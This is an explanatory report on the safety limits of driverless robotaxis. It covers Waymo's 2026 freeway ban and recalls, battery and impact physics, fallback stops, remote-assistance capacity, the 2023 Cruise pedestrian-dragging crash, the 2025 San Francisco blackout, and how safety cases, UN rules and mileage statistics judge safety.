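According to Rivers, the other incident that led to the order happened a day later, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break, in which a police car with flashing lights weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind it. Officers use this to clear debris or to slow drivers approaching a crash. A Waymo tried to get past and moved briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

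A traffic break is even harder to monitor than a row of cones because it moves, it isn't on any map, and the road ahead of the police car looks open. Even a human driver who has never seen one will usually stay back, because an officer who is swerving with the car's lights on plainly doesn't want to be passed. The published accounts don't explain why the robotaxi tried to pass.

On 11 November the DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The department called the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering zones where people were working. The order became public on 17 November. By then Waymo had paused all its driverless freeway trips, in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo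 pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel and kept running its service on ordinary streets.

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns junctions where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the junction recall came after a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had already finished updating the software for the junction fault on 6 November.

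When Rivers wrote on 30 November, the closed-lane recall had no software fix, so the interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. California will lift its restriction only when Waymo shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway hazards.

### Why Waymo gave up the whole freeway

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, and it says its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. The DMV acted on the harm that could have happened. With the braking and response time used above, a car at 65 mph needs 120 metres to stop, compared with 21 metres at 25 mph, and it carries nearly seven times the energy. The crash record is also weak evidence about this danger. In January, Waymo described its published comparison as one against human crash rates on surface streets, which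 doesn't cover crews working behind cones beside 65 mph traffic.

Waymo could remove freeways from the domain quickly because it did not have to fix the fault first. In May it imposed the restriction one day after the cars drove between the cones, while the software fix took another six weeks to reach the whole fleet. Waymo also owns every car, so it had no private owners to notify or persuade.

Somebody still has to decide to withdraw the permission. Waymo's cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents in the five weeks to 6 November, and the freeway service kept running. A company loses money when it restricts where or when its cars can drive, which is a good reason for a regulator to have the same power. An earlier trigger, such as an automatic suspension after a set number of entries into closed lanes, would have made the decision depend less on the company's or the regulator's judgement.

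Waymo's domain was defined too coarsely to prevent the incidents. Every car was on an allowed type of road, in an approved area and at an approved time of day. The danger came from temporary closures, which the domain didn't address. Adding "except closed lanes" would have changed little, because a car that doesn't detect a closure can't detect that it has left its domain. Waymo could enforce a limit only on something its software could reliably identify, which was whether the road was a freeway.

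The remedy therefore restricts much more driving than the fault affected. Trips that would have used an open, empty freeway now go through city streets, where the cars drive more slowly but meet more junctions, cyclists and pedestrians. Waymo has not published figures showing whether this makes passengers and other road users safer overall.

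## Limits from energy, range and mass

A physical limit still holds when the car misreads the road, unlike a rule against driving in closed lanes. But battery charge limits only how far the car can drive, not how hard it can hit someone.

### What a nearly empty car can do

A car of mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy

E = ½mv²

A 2,200 kg car carries about 0.14 megajoules (MJ) at 25 miles per hour and 0.93 MJ at 65.

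An 80 kWh battery holds 288 MJ (1 kWh is 3.6 MJ), about 310 times the car's kinetic energy at 65 mph. Even with 1% of its charge left, it could bring the car up to that speed three times, ignoring losses. A battery too small to get the car to 25 mph would hold less than 0.04 kWh, enough to travel about 200 metres if the car used 0.3 kWh a mile. No useful robotaxi can therefore have a battery small enough to make it harmless.

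A car with a smaller battery can still have a long range. *Robotaxi Report #6* (Juurikas, 2026) cites specifications for Tesla's two-seat Cybercab from a filing with the US Environmental Protection Agency. The car weighs 1,412 kg and has a battery of about 48 kWh, yet the filing lists a range of 418 miles. Tesla had earlier cited about 300 miles, and final ratings are usually lower than the figures in such filings.

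### Speed, mass and injury

In *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, Monfort and Mueller (2024) analysed 202 crashes in which the front of a vehicle hit a pedestrian aged 16 or over. Their databases contained too many severe cases, so they weighted the sample to match national figures. The table shows their results beside the kinetic energy of a 2,200 kg car. Its figures for the risk of death at 25 mph and the risk of serious injury at 50 mph come from their formulas.

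| Impact speed | Car's energy | Serious injury or death | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 0.09 MJ | 18% | 1% |
| 25 mph | 0.14 MJ | 32% | about 3% |
| 35 mph | 0.27 MJ | 67% | 19% |
| 50 mph | 0.55 MJ | about 95% | over 80% |

Between 20 and 35 mph, a vehicle's kinetic energy triples, but the risk of death rises nineteenfold. The risk estimates are less certain at high speeds, because three quarters of the impacts were at about 38 mph or less. An older American study estimated that the risk of death reaches 10% at 24 mph, whereas Monfort and Mueller estimated that it does so at 31 mph. Neither figure should be applied to children, whom the newer study excluded.

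Mass makes much less difference to a pedestrian. IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, explains that even a small car vastly outweighs a person. If a car of mass M hits a person of mass m and the two move off together, the energy that goes into deforming them is

½ × [Mm / (M + m)] × v²

When a car hits a pedestrian at a given speed, the energy of the impact is proportional to their reduced mass, which is the product of the two masses divided by their sum. For a 75 kg person, the reduced mass is 72.5 kg with a 2,200 kg car and 70.2 kg with an 1,100 kg car. Halving the car's mass therefore halves its kinetic energy but reduces the energy of the impact by only 3%. The shape of the front matters more. At 27 mph, a car of median height had a 30% chance of causing serious injury, compared with 62% for a median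 pickup, whose front end was 13 inches higher.

When two vehicles collide, their masses are similar enough for the difference to affect the harm. IIHS's *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits* (2025) compares driver deaths per million vehicles registered for a year. Each extra 500 pounds on a pickup already heavier than the 4,000-pound average was associated with seven more deaths in the cars it hit. For cars below the average, the same extra weight was associated with 17 fewer deaths among their own drivers and one more in the other car. Making a heavy robotaxi lighter would therefore protect other people, but making a light one lighter would mostly endanger its own passengers.

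A pavement delivery robot can weigh less than an adult and still seriously injure a child. *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* describes tests in which a 60 kg service robot hit a 15 kg child dummy in the chest. At 3.1 metres per second (about 7 mph), the robot had 288 joules of kinetic energy, less than a four-hundredth of the car's energy at 25 mph, but the estimated risk of severe chest injury was 32%. For a 133 kg mobility device at the same speed, the risk was 51%. At 1.5 metres per second, roughly walking pace, the tests showed no significant risk of serious injury.

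### Nuro's small delivery vehicle

US law already applies lighter rules to small, slow vehicles. A low-speed vehicle has four wheels, a top speed between 20 and 25 mph and a maximum loaded weight below 1,361 kg (3,000 pounds). NHTSA's *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020) explains that the agency created the class in 1998, when people had begun driving vehicles the size of golf carts on public roads. The agency saw no need for the full set of car standards because the vehicles were limited in speed and weight and people mostly used them in planned communities and on golf courses.

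An exemption from parts of the federal safety standards let Nuro, a Californian company, build a driverless delivery vehicle called the R2X without mirrors or a standard windscreen. It also waived a rule about how soon the reversing camera's picture must disappear. The R2X had no seats, and Nuro's *Petition for Exemption from Certain Provisions of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard* (2018) argued that the vehicle's unladen weight of roughly 2,500 pounds kept its kinetic energy "perhaps uniquely low among motor vehicles".

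At 25 mph, the empty R2X would have about 0.07 MJ of kinetic energy, half as much as the 2,200 kg car. For a pedestrian, though, the speed cap and the planned soft front end matter more than the weight. Some critics objected that Nuro had supplied no evidence that its pedestrian "crumple zones" worked. Light vehicles usually protect their occupants less well, but the R2X carries no passengers. For the same reason, the vehicle and its cargo could be sacrificed in an unavoidable crash.

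NHTSA compared the R2X with an otherwise identical vehicle that had the equipment the R2X lacked. Because both would use the same driving software, the agency did not assess how well the R2X drove. The exemption therefore supports the claim that an empty vehicle doesn't need mirrors, but it is not evidence of how often that vehicle would crash.

Nuro has since turned to passenger cars. Its *First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), written for Texas, describes driverless Lucid Gravity cars with a top speed of 45 mph. By Monfort and Mueller's formula, a pedestrian hit at that speed has about a 60% risk of death, compared with 3% at the R2X's top speed. Other companies are still interested in low-speed vehicles. NHTSA's *Notice of receipt of application for temporary exemption* concerns a driverless one from Robomart.

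### One charge and a whole fleet

Suppose that a robotaxi can drive 200 miles on a charge and has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, roughly the rate in Waymo's crash record. Its chance of an injury crash on one charge is

200 × 0.67 / 1,000,000 = 0.000134

or about 1 in 7,500. That sounds reassuring, but Waymo (2026) reported in March that its cars were driving over 4 million miles a week. This distance takes 20,000 such charges, so the fleet would have two or three injury crashes every week.

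Smaller batteries wouldn't change the total risk. Halving the range to 100 miles would halve the risk per charge, but the fleet would need twice as many charges. Its 4 million miles, divided among about 4,000 cars, come to 1,000 miles per car, so each car would recharge more often. The price of electricity does little to discourage driving either. Juurikas cites a 2019 model by Adam Millard-Ball of UCLA, in which a driverless car could cruise slowly for about 50 cents an hour, less than parking costs almost anywhere.

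Range sets a firm limit on how far a single car can drive after losing contact with its company. With 200 miles of charge, it could drive for at most eight hours at 25 mph. Range limits harm much less when a fault affects every car at once. If a bad software update made crashes ten times as frequent, 4,000 fully charged cars could drive 800,000 miles and have about five injury crashes before they needed to recharge. The company would have to order them off the road much sooner.

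A cap on the number of vehicles limits the fleet more directly. NHTSA limited Nuro to 2,500 exempt vehicles in any 12 months. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, the same annual limit applies for two years to Zoox, a robotaxi company, for a total of 5,000 cars. But if those cars each drove 1,000 miles a week, they would cover 5 million miles, more than Waymo's whole fleet did in March. Only a limit on total miles would cap the fleet's exposure.

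### Keeping enough charge to finish

Before a robotaxi accepts a trip, the software that assigns rides has to check that the car can complete it and still reach a charger:

E_now ≥ E_pickup + E_trip + E_depot + E_reserve

The left side is the energy in the battery. The first three terms on the right are the energy needed to reach the passenger, make the trip and drive on to a depot, and the last is a reserve.

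Suppose a car has 8 kWh left and uses 0.3 kWh a mile. The passenger is 3 miles away, the trip is 10 miles, and the nearest depot is 6 miles beyond the destination. The car needs 5.7 kWh for the 19 miles. A reserve of 4 kWh brings the total to 9.7 kWh, more than the car has, so the software should refuse the trip and send the car to charge.

The car needs the reserve because every number in the calculation is an estimate. Software infers the remaining charge from the battery's voltage and the current flowing in and out, and cold weather or ageing can reduce how much of that charge the car can use. Hills, heating and detours increase consumption. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8 kWh, a reserve of 2.4 kWh would be too small on about one in 740 trips that start right at the limit. Juurikas puts Waymo's service at roughly 500,000 paid rides a week. If one ride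 in a hundred started at the limit, about seven cars a week would run out of charge.

This calculation can fail in a traffic jam, because the car drains its battery without getting any closer to a depot. If the computers, sensors and air conditioning together draw 2.5 kilowatts, three hours in a stationary queue use 7.5 kWh, enough for 25 miles of driving. A reserve based only on distance would not account for this. Jams also trap many cars at once, so a reserve that is enough on ordinary days could be too small for cars across a whole district.

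The energy reserve works best as a hard constraint when a car is deciding whether to accept a trip, and as a soft one once it is on the road. A car that has dipped into its reserve shouldn't stop in a traffic lane to save the rest, since the reserve is there to get it somewhere safe. Companies have an incentive to keep reserves small, because a car earns nothing while it charges.

### Running flat in traffic

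Few published accounts describe robotaxis running out of charge in traffic. The main case is from San Francisco on 4 July 2026, as crowds left a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge. *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge, and that some lost power and needed towing. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) and *Waymo robotaxis disabled and towed during San Francisco's July 4 gridlock* (Alvarez, 2026) also describe cars with empty batteries. Juurikas counts more than a dozen dead cars and says that pedestrians pushed dead cars out of the road, but ABC7 San Francisco doesn't say how many lost power.

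Waymo blamed extreme congestion for disrupting "several" vehicles and said it was looking at ways to handle major traffic disruptions better. It hasn't said how much charge the cars had when they entered the area, so outsiders can't tell whether the reserves were too small or the jam was exceptionally long. Each car that ran out of charge would also have worsened the jam and further drained the batteries of the cars behind it.

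Many people in the area lost mobile phone service. Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without communications can't get remote help, and that a few dozen remote assistants couldn't free 100 cars at once. Even with a good connection, a car with a flat battery needs a tow truck or someone to push it. Waymo's cars had also blocked streets in December 2025, but Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) attributes that episode to a power cut that darkened traffic lights across a third of the city. A charged car stopped by dark traffic lights can drive away once its software or a remote assistant decides what it should do.

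A car that stops with an empty battery can still cause harm. It has no kinetic energy, but it may block an ambulance, and on a freeway it could be hit from behind by vehicles that may each carry nearly a megajoule. A pavement robot that runs out of charge is far less dangerous, although it could still force a wheelchair user into the road.

Low charge should trigger a fallback while the car can still reach a parking space, but the available public documents don't establish that operators must ensure this. Under Nuro's Texas plan, cars will stop safely after a significant fault or on leaving their operational design domain. The plan specifically mentions snow, ice, heavy rain and heavy fog, but not low charge. The domain that California approved for Waymo doesn't specify a minimum charge either, although the legal definition allows one under "other domain constraints". A minimum charge would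 be easier to enforce than a ban on entering closed lanes, because a car can measure its battery much more reliably than it can recognise a row of cones.

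## Stopping when a limit is reached

A ban on driving in snow or a minimum battery charge helps only if the car has something safe to do when it reaches the limit. Engineers call that action the fallback, and the car also needs one when a part breaks. The fallback is meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable and usually stopped state, when the trip cannot or should not continue.

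The term "minimal risk condition" is misleading. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that it means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, though not necessarily to the lowest possible level. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) notes that the standard definition also gives no criteria for judging whether a particular stop is acceptable.

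### Drive on, pull over or stop in the lane

Cruise (2024), a robotaxi company that General Motors mostly owned, ranked its cars' failures by how much driving ability they left:

| Degraded state | What has failed | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Something harmless that needs repair | Finishes its shift |
| 2 | Part of a safety system, but the car can still drive | Finishes the trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and returns to the depot |
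| 3 | Something that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over and parks |
| 4 | Part of the main driving system | Slows gradually, using the backup system to steer clear of junctions |
| 5 | The whole main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

Circumstances can leave the car with only a worse option. In the consortium's example, a car that has lost its main power supply in stop-and-go traffic may drain its reserve power before it reaches the side of the road. A broken axle or a flooded road can also force it to stop where it is. If a swarm of insects covers several sensors at once, the driving system may not be able to carry out a fallback. The consortium would still have the car brake in its lane, because otherwise it would roll on until it hit something.

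Whether a damaged car should pull over or stay put depends on whether a short movement is riskier than a long wait in traffic. Suppose pulling over carries a 1 in 2,000 chance of a collision and a tow truck takes 20 minutes to arrive. If a car stopped in a freeway lane has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hit each minute, waiting there is about 40 times as dangerous as pulling over. On a quiet street, where the chance might be 1 in 100,000 a minute, staying in the lane is safer.

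### Backup brakes, steering, power and computing

If the power assistance fails in an ordinary car, the driver can still brake by pushing hard on the pedal and steer by turning the wheel. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel needs backup machinery for both jobs. A typical design has two braking units, either of which can stop the car, and a steering motor with two sets of windings and electronics. A second computer runs simpler software that can stop the car.

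The backups need a separate power supply, or one electrical fault could disable both sets. If the computers, sensors and steering draw 2 kilowatts, a 0.1 kWh reserve lasts three minutes. That is plenty of time to reach a clear shoulder but may be too little to cross three lanes of jammed traffic. The consortium also wants a stopped car to stay still without power, which a mechanical parking lock can ensure.

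A car that has lost one of its two braking units can still brake normally, but it no longer has a backup. Suppose each unit fails on average once in 10,000 hours. The chance that the second unit fails is 1 in 60,000 during a ten-minute drive to the depot and 1 in 1,000 over a ten-hour shift, which is a good reason to send the car back.

An aircraft relies on its backups for longer than a car does because it can't stop in the air. If one engine fails on a twin-engined airliner over an ocean, the other may have to run for three hours to reach a runway. At the same rate of one failure per 10,000 hours, the chance of that engine failing on the way would be about 1 in 3,300. A car that needs its last braking unit for ten seconds has a 1 in 3.6 million chance of losing it in that time. Aircraft therefore need far more reliable parts, or more copies of them, to be as safe.

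### What remote staff can do

When a car cannot determine how to proceed, it can request help from a person in an operations centre. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told US Senator Edward Markey that its remote staff can only give information or advice, and that the lorry follows a suggestion only if it can do so safely. Waymo's staff also advise, for example by suggesting a path around an obstacle. Waymo has built a tool that lets trained staff move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training. Tesla lets staff drive a car directly, at up to 10 mph, if all other options have failed.

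Remote staff can't respond fast enough to steer a car out of an imminent crash. Waymo's letter to the senator gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. The person then needs seconds to look at the scene and answer. In five seconds, a car at 65 mph travels 145 metres.

If the connection drops, Waymo's cars look for a place to pull over, and Aurora's lorries can leave the freeway by themselves. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, objects that this assumes the car can pull over without help. The objection is strongest when the car requested help because it couldn't find a way forward, since a car that only needed its plan confirmed can probably pull over by itself.

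Remote workers can also give wrong advice. The companies told Senator Markey that their cars would reject dangerous suggestions, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. Outsiders can't tell how often cars depend on such advice, because all seven companies Markey questioned refused to say how often their staff intervene.

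### Seventy people for three thousand cars

Waymo (2026) reported in February that about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one person for every 43 cars. That is enough staff while requests are rare and short. Suppose each request takes 30 seconds to answer, so that 70 people can handle 140 a minute. If every car asks for help every half hour, 100 requests arrive each minute and nobody waits long. If the cars ask twice as often, 200 arrive each minute and the queue grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, a car joining the queue would wait more than four minutes.

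A company can hire enough staff for the busiest hour it expects, but in an emergency hundreds of cars may need help at once. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary. Staff capacity then limits the size of the fleet, which works best if the company acts before requests start to queue.

Tired staff also answer less reliably. *Risk Assessment for Remote Operation of Level 4 Automated Driving Systems* (Ma, Correa Jullian and colleagues, 2024) identifies 20 hazard scenarios for a model fleet, some of which begin with human error, and makes the fleet operator responsible for training, suitable working conditions and reliable communications. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks, whereas Tesla's typically do seven and a half hours of active work.

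### The Cruise crash of October 2023

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light in central San Francisco. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, but oncoming traffic stopped her in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

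The Cruise car began to brake a quarter of a second before it hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph. It ran over her with a front wheel and stopped within two seconds. About a twentieth of a second later, it set off again to pull over. It dragged her roughly 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph before it detected that its wheels were slipping and stopped. According to Koopman, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet without that second stop.

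The engineering firm Exponent investigated the crash for Cruise and found no broken hardware or software that had contributed to it. Cruise had programmed its cars to make an emergency stop after a serious frontal collision but to pull over after a milder side collision. Just before the impact, the relevant lidar sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car, and the car began to pull over. It was already in the outermost lane, where the pullover should have ended, but the software rejected the spot because the map had the edge of that lane wrong.

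Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their permission to move, because its recent data suggested that it had hit a pedestrian and then lost track of her. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Koopman says it could have stopped in time if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead. Exponent thought the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. At 18.4 mph, a car braking at 8 m/s² needs 4.2 metres to stop, so the software and brakes had just under 0.3 seconds to respond.

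Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the collision software so that it would not wrongly pull over after a crash, according to a copy of the federal recall entry, *Cruise Llc*. On 24 October, California's DMV suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because Cruise had not told officials about the dragging at their first meeting. A law firm hired by Cruise found that its staff had tried to show regulators the full video but had not mentioned the dragging aloud, and that poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. The firm did not find that Cruise had meant to mislead them. The chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and the company laid off 24% of its staff (Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024)).

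### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

A fire at a substation started the power cut on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and a backlog of requests built up.

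Waymo (2026) told state regulators that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm the requests rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars sat at dark junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its ride service at 5:55 pm. By 11 pm the fleet had logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the others. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops for ordinary traffic and other causes.

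The city's account is more serious. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stalled Waymo blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and firefighters at the substation had to move a third. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The agency counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, up from six the previous Saturday. It believes many more went unrecorded, though it can't always separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

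Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. The suspension stopped new rides but did not move cars that were already stuck.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The timing supports this, since Waymo detected dark traffic signals at noon and kept taking passengers for almost six hours. The company has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. Staff can also mark an area as blacked out, so cars there ask for confirmation less often.

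At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and described better training for hotline staff and a system for handling urgent problems first. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo would not say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond. The changes to the cars are specific to dark signals, so a different emergency could still overwhelm the same staff.

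### Places where stopping is dangerous

A loaded freight train can need a mile or more to stop, so it may not be able to avoid hitting a car that breaks down on a railway crossing. In Cruise's fifth degraded state, a car would stop in its lane even if the lane ran across the tracks. The best protection is a rule against entering a crossing until there is room for the whole car on the far side. If something fails while the car is on the crossing and it can still move, it should drive slowly off the tracks before stopping.

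On a freeway, the danger of stopping in a lane comes from the traffic behind. Suppose a lorry swerves around a stopped robotaxi, and the driver behind the lorry, travelling at 65 mph, first sees the robotaxi 60 metres ahead. If that driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², they will still be going about 55 mph when they hit it. Reaching the shoulder is therefore worth some risk, provided that the robotaxi can confirm nobody is underneath it.

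A car that freezes in front of a fire engine delays help for someone else, even if the car itself is in no danger. Dealing with the car also takes firefighters away from the emergency. In San Francisco, they first try to direct it with hand signals and then speak to the company through the car's external speaker. If that fails, the company can release the car for them to move.

When many cars stop at once, other drivers may have no clear lane to get around them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of hundreds of stopped robotaxis blocking roads after an earthquake, when the phone network may also be down. SFMTA has asked the state to require each company to have an emergency plan that matches the size of its fleet, and to rehearse that plan with public agencies when asked.

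## Testing whether the limits work

Cruise's pullover routine worked in ordinary traffic but failed when a person was underneath the car. Developers look for such failures before release with hazard analysis, simulation, track trials and supervised driving. After release, the crash record shows how accurate their predictions were.

### What each kind of test can show

Hazard analysis starts on paper. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo's engineers look for causes of harm, including faults, gaps in the specification and foreseeable misuse. They estimate how likely each cause is and the worst injury it could plausibly lead to, then address the causes whose risk exceeds a set level. The analysis can reveal a design flaw before anyone builds the car, such as both braking units sharing a fuse, but it misses hazards that nobody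 thinks of.

Simulation lets engineers repeat a dangerous event thousands of times without hurting anyone. Waymo simulates conflicts that other road users start, such as a driver running a red light, and compares its software with a model of an unimpaired, attentive human driver. Each group of scenarios has a minimum passing score. Engineers can also run a scenario with and without a particular limit, which is the easiest way to isolate its effect. But a simulator that gives the planner a perfect list of objects can't expose a rule that fails because the car doesn't recognise something.

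In one simulation study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The second result is more informative, because a driver who obeys the law starts few fatal conflicts.

Tests on a closed track use real brakes, tyres and sensors, so engineers can check whether the car stops where the simulator predicted and whether it detects a dummy moving out from behind a van. But they can stage only a small number of situations, all of which they choose themselves.

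Supervised driving exposes the car to events that testers didn't plan, with a trained person ready to take over. The crash rate therefore reflects the car and the person together. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that supervised cars in San Francisco crashed about as often as human drivers, but this doesn't show how often they would have crashed unsupervised. To estimate that, developers simulate what would have happened if the person hadn't intervened. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), 6.1 million supervised miles were enough to detect moderate or large differences in the rate of minor collisions, but not of severe ones, which are too rare.

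Rare hazards can also add up. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, warn that cars may face many hazards that are each very rare. If there are 1,000 such hazards and each occurs once in 100 million miles, a car will meet one of them every 100,000 miles on average. A developer who tests for 10 million miles will meet about 95 different hazards, and fixing those will remove less than a tenth of the danger.

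### One claim and its evidence

A safety case sets out a developer's claims about the car and explains why the tests support them. For example, a developer might claim that in fog the car can always stop within the distance at which it detects a stationary object. The developer could support this claim with track measurements of detection range in artificial fog, brake tests on wet tarmac, and software logs showing that the speed cap took effect whenever visibility fell.

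A reviewer then looks for ways the claim could be false even if all that evidence is sound. Perhaps the track tests used a white van, and the car detects a dark one 20 metres later. The developer must then run more tests, lower the speed cap or narrow the claim.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, centers on this kind of argument. It gives developers long lists of unusual conditions to consider and recommends adding up the risks of the whole system, whereas older practice often judges each hazard separately. It also requires indicators that can show after release that a claim was wrong. For the fog claim, a developer could count how often a car first detects an obstacle too late to stop.

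Koopman and Widen point out that under UL 4600, whoever writes the safety case defines what "safe" means. A developer can therefore write a rigorous argument for an undemanding goal. Independent reviewers need to examine the goal as well as the evidence.

### How Waymo approves a release

Favarò and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, list twelve criteria that the company uses to decide whether any unreasonable risk remains:

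| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How an attacker could interfere, and with what result |
| Verification and validation | Whether each written requirement has passed its test |
| Collision avoidance | Simulated conflicts, compared with an attentive human |
| Predicted collisions | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity |
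| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Road rules | Compliance in set scenarios and on the road |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Situations that could cause grave injury, and how often new ones appear |
| Conservative severity | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
| Risk management | Every remaining risk above "very low", with a deadline |
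| Field safety | Dangers that emerge after release |

The person in charge of each method reports on the new software. A committee of senior managers makes a recommendation, and the Safety Board decides. There is no formula for combining the twelve results. Any one result can block a release, but a weak one doesn't do so automatically.

The board also decides how much the new software may drive. It can exclude dense fog from the operational design domain, release the software to a few cars at first, and cap the fleet's mileage in total or in each city. A mileage cap limits the harm from a fault not detected by any of the twelve criteria. If a fault causes one injury per million miles and the cap is 500,000 miles, the expected harm is half an injury.

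A separate team writes the safety case, in which it examines whether the criteria are reasonable and whether staff apply them properly. However, Favarò and colleagues don't publish the numerical targets, so outsiders can see what Waymo measures but not how bad a result would have to be to stop a release.

### The UN regulation

The UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that these systems must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers need an audited safety management system, credible test tools, recorders for safety data, and continuous monitoring after release.

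The rules come in two forms: UN Regulation 185, for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and a parallel Global Technical Regulation, which gives other countries a basis for their own laws. China, for example, is writing a more detailed national rule from the draft, according to GlobalAutoRegs' tracking page, *ADS* (2026). Both forms rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to the forum's records as reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs. This approach suits software that changes every few weeks, but two national authorities could read the same safety case differently. The forum's working party was still drafting guidance on interpretation in the summer.

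The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month, which was too early for this regulation.

### How many miles would prove that a car is safe

Suppose that cars kill people at a rate of λ deaths per mile. The chance that they drive n miles without a death is e^(−λn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs enough deathless miles to bring that chance down to 5%:

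e^(−λn) = 0.05, so n = 3.0 / λ

A test with no failures can only put an upper limit on the failure rate, and more runs lower that limit. After 300 braking runs on a track without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the brakes fail less than once in 100 runs.

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a rate no higher than that. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

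Showing that the cars are better than people takes much longer. If their true death rate is λ_c and the human rate is λ_h, the number of miles needed is roughly

n = λ_c × (2.49 / (λ_h − λ_c))²

The factor 2.49 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement and a 5% chance of giving a false positive when there is none. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the test requires 11 billion miles of driving if the cars are 20% safer than human drivers. If the cars are twice as safe, the formula gives about 1.1 billion miles.

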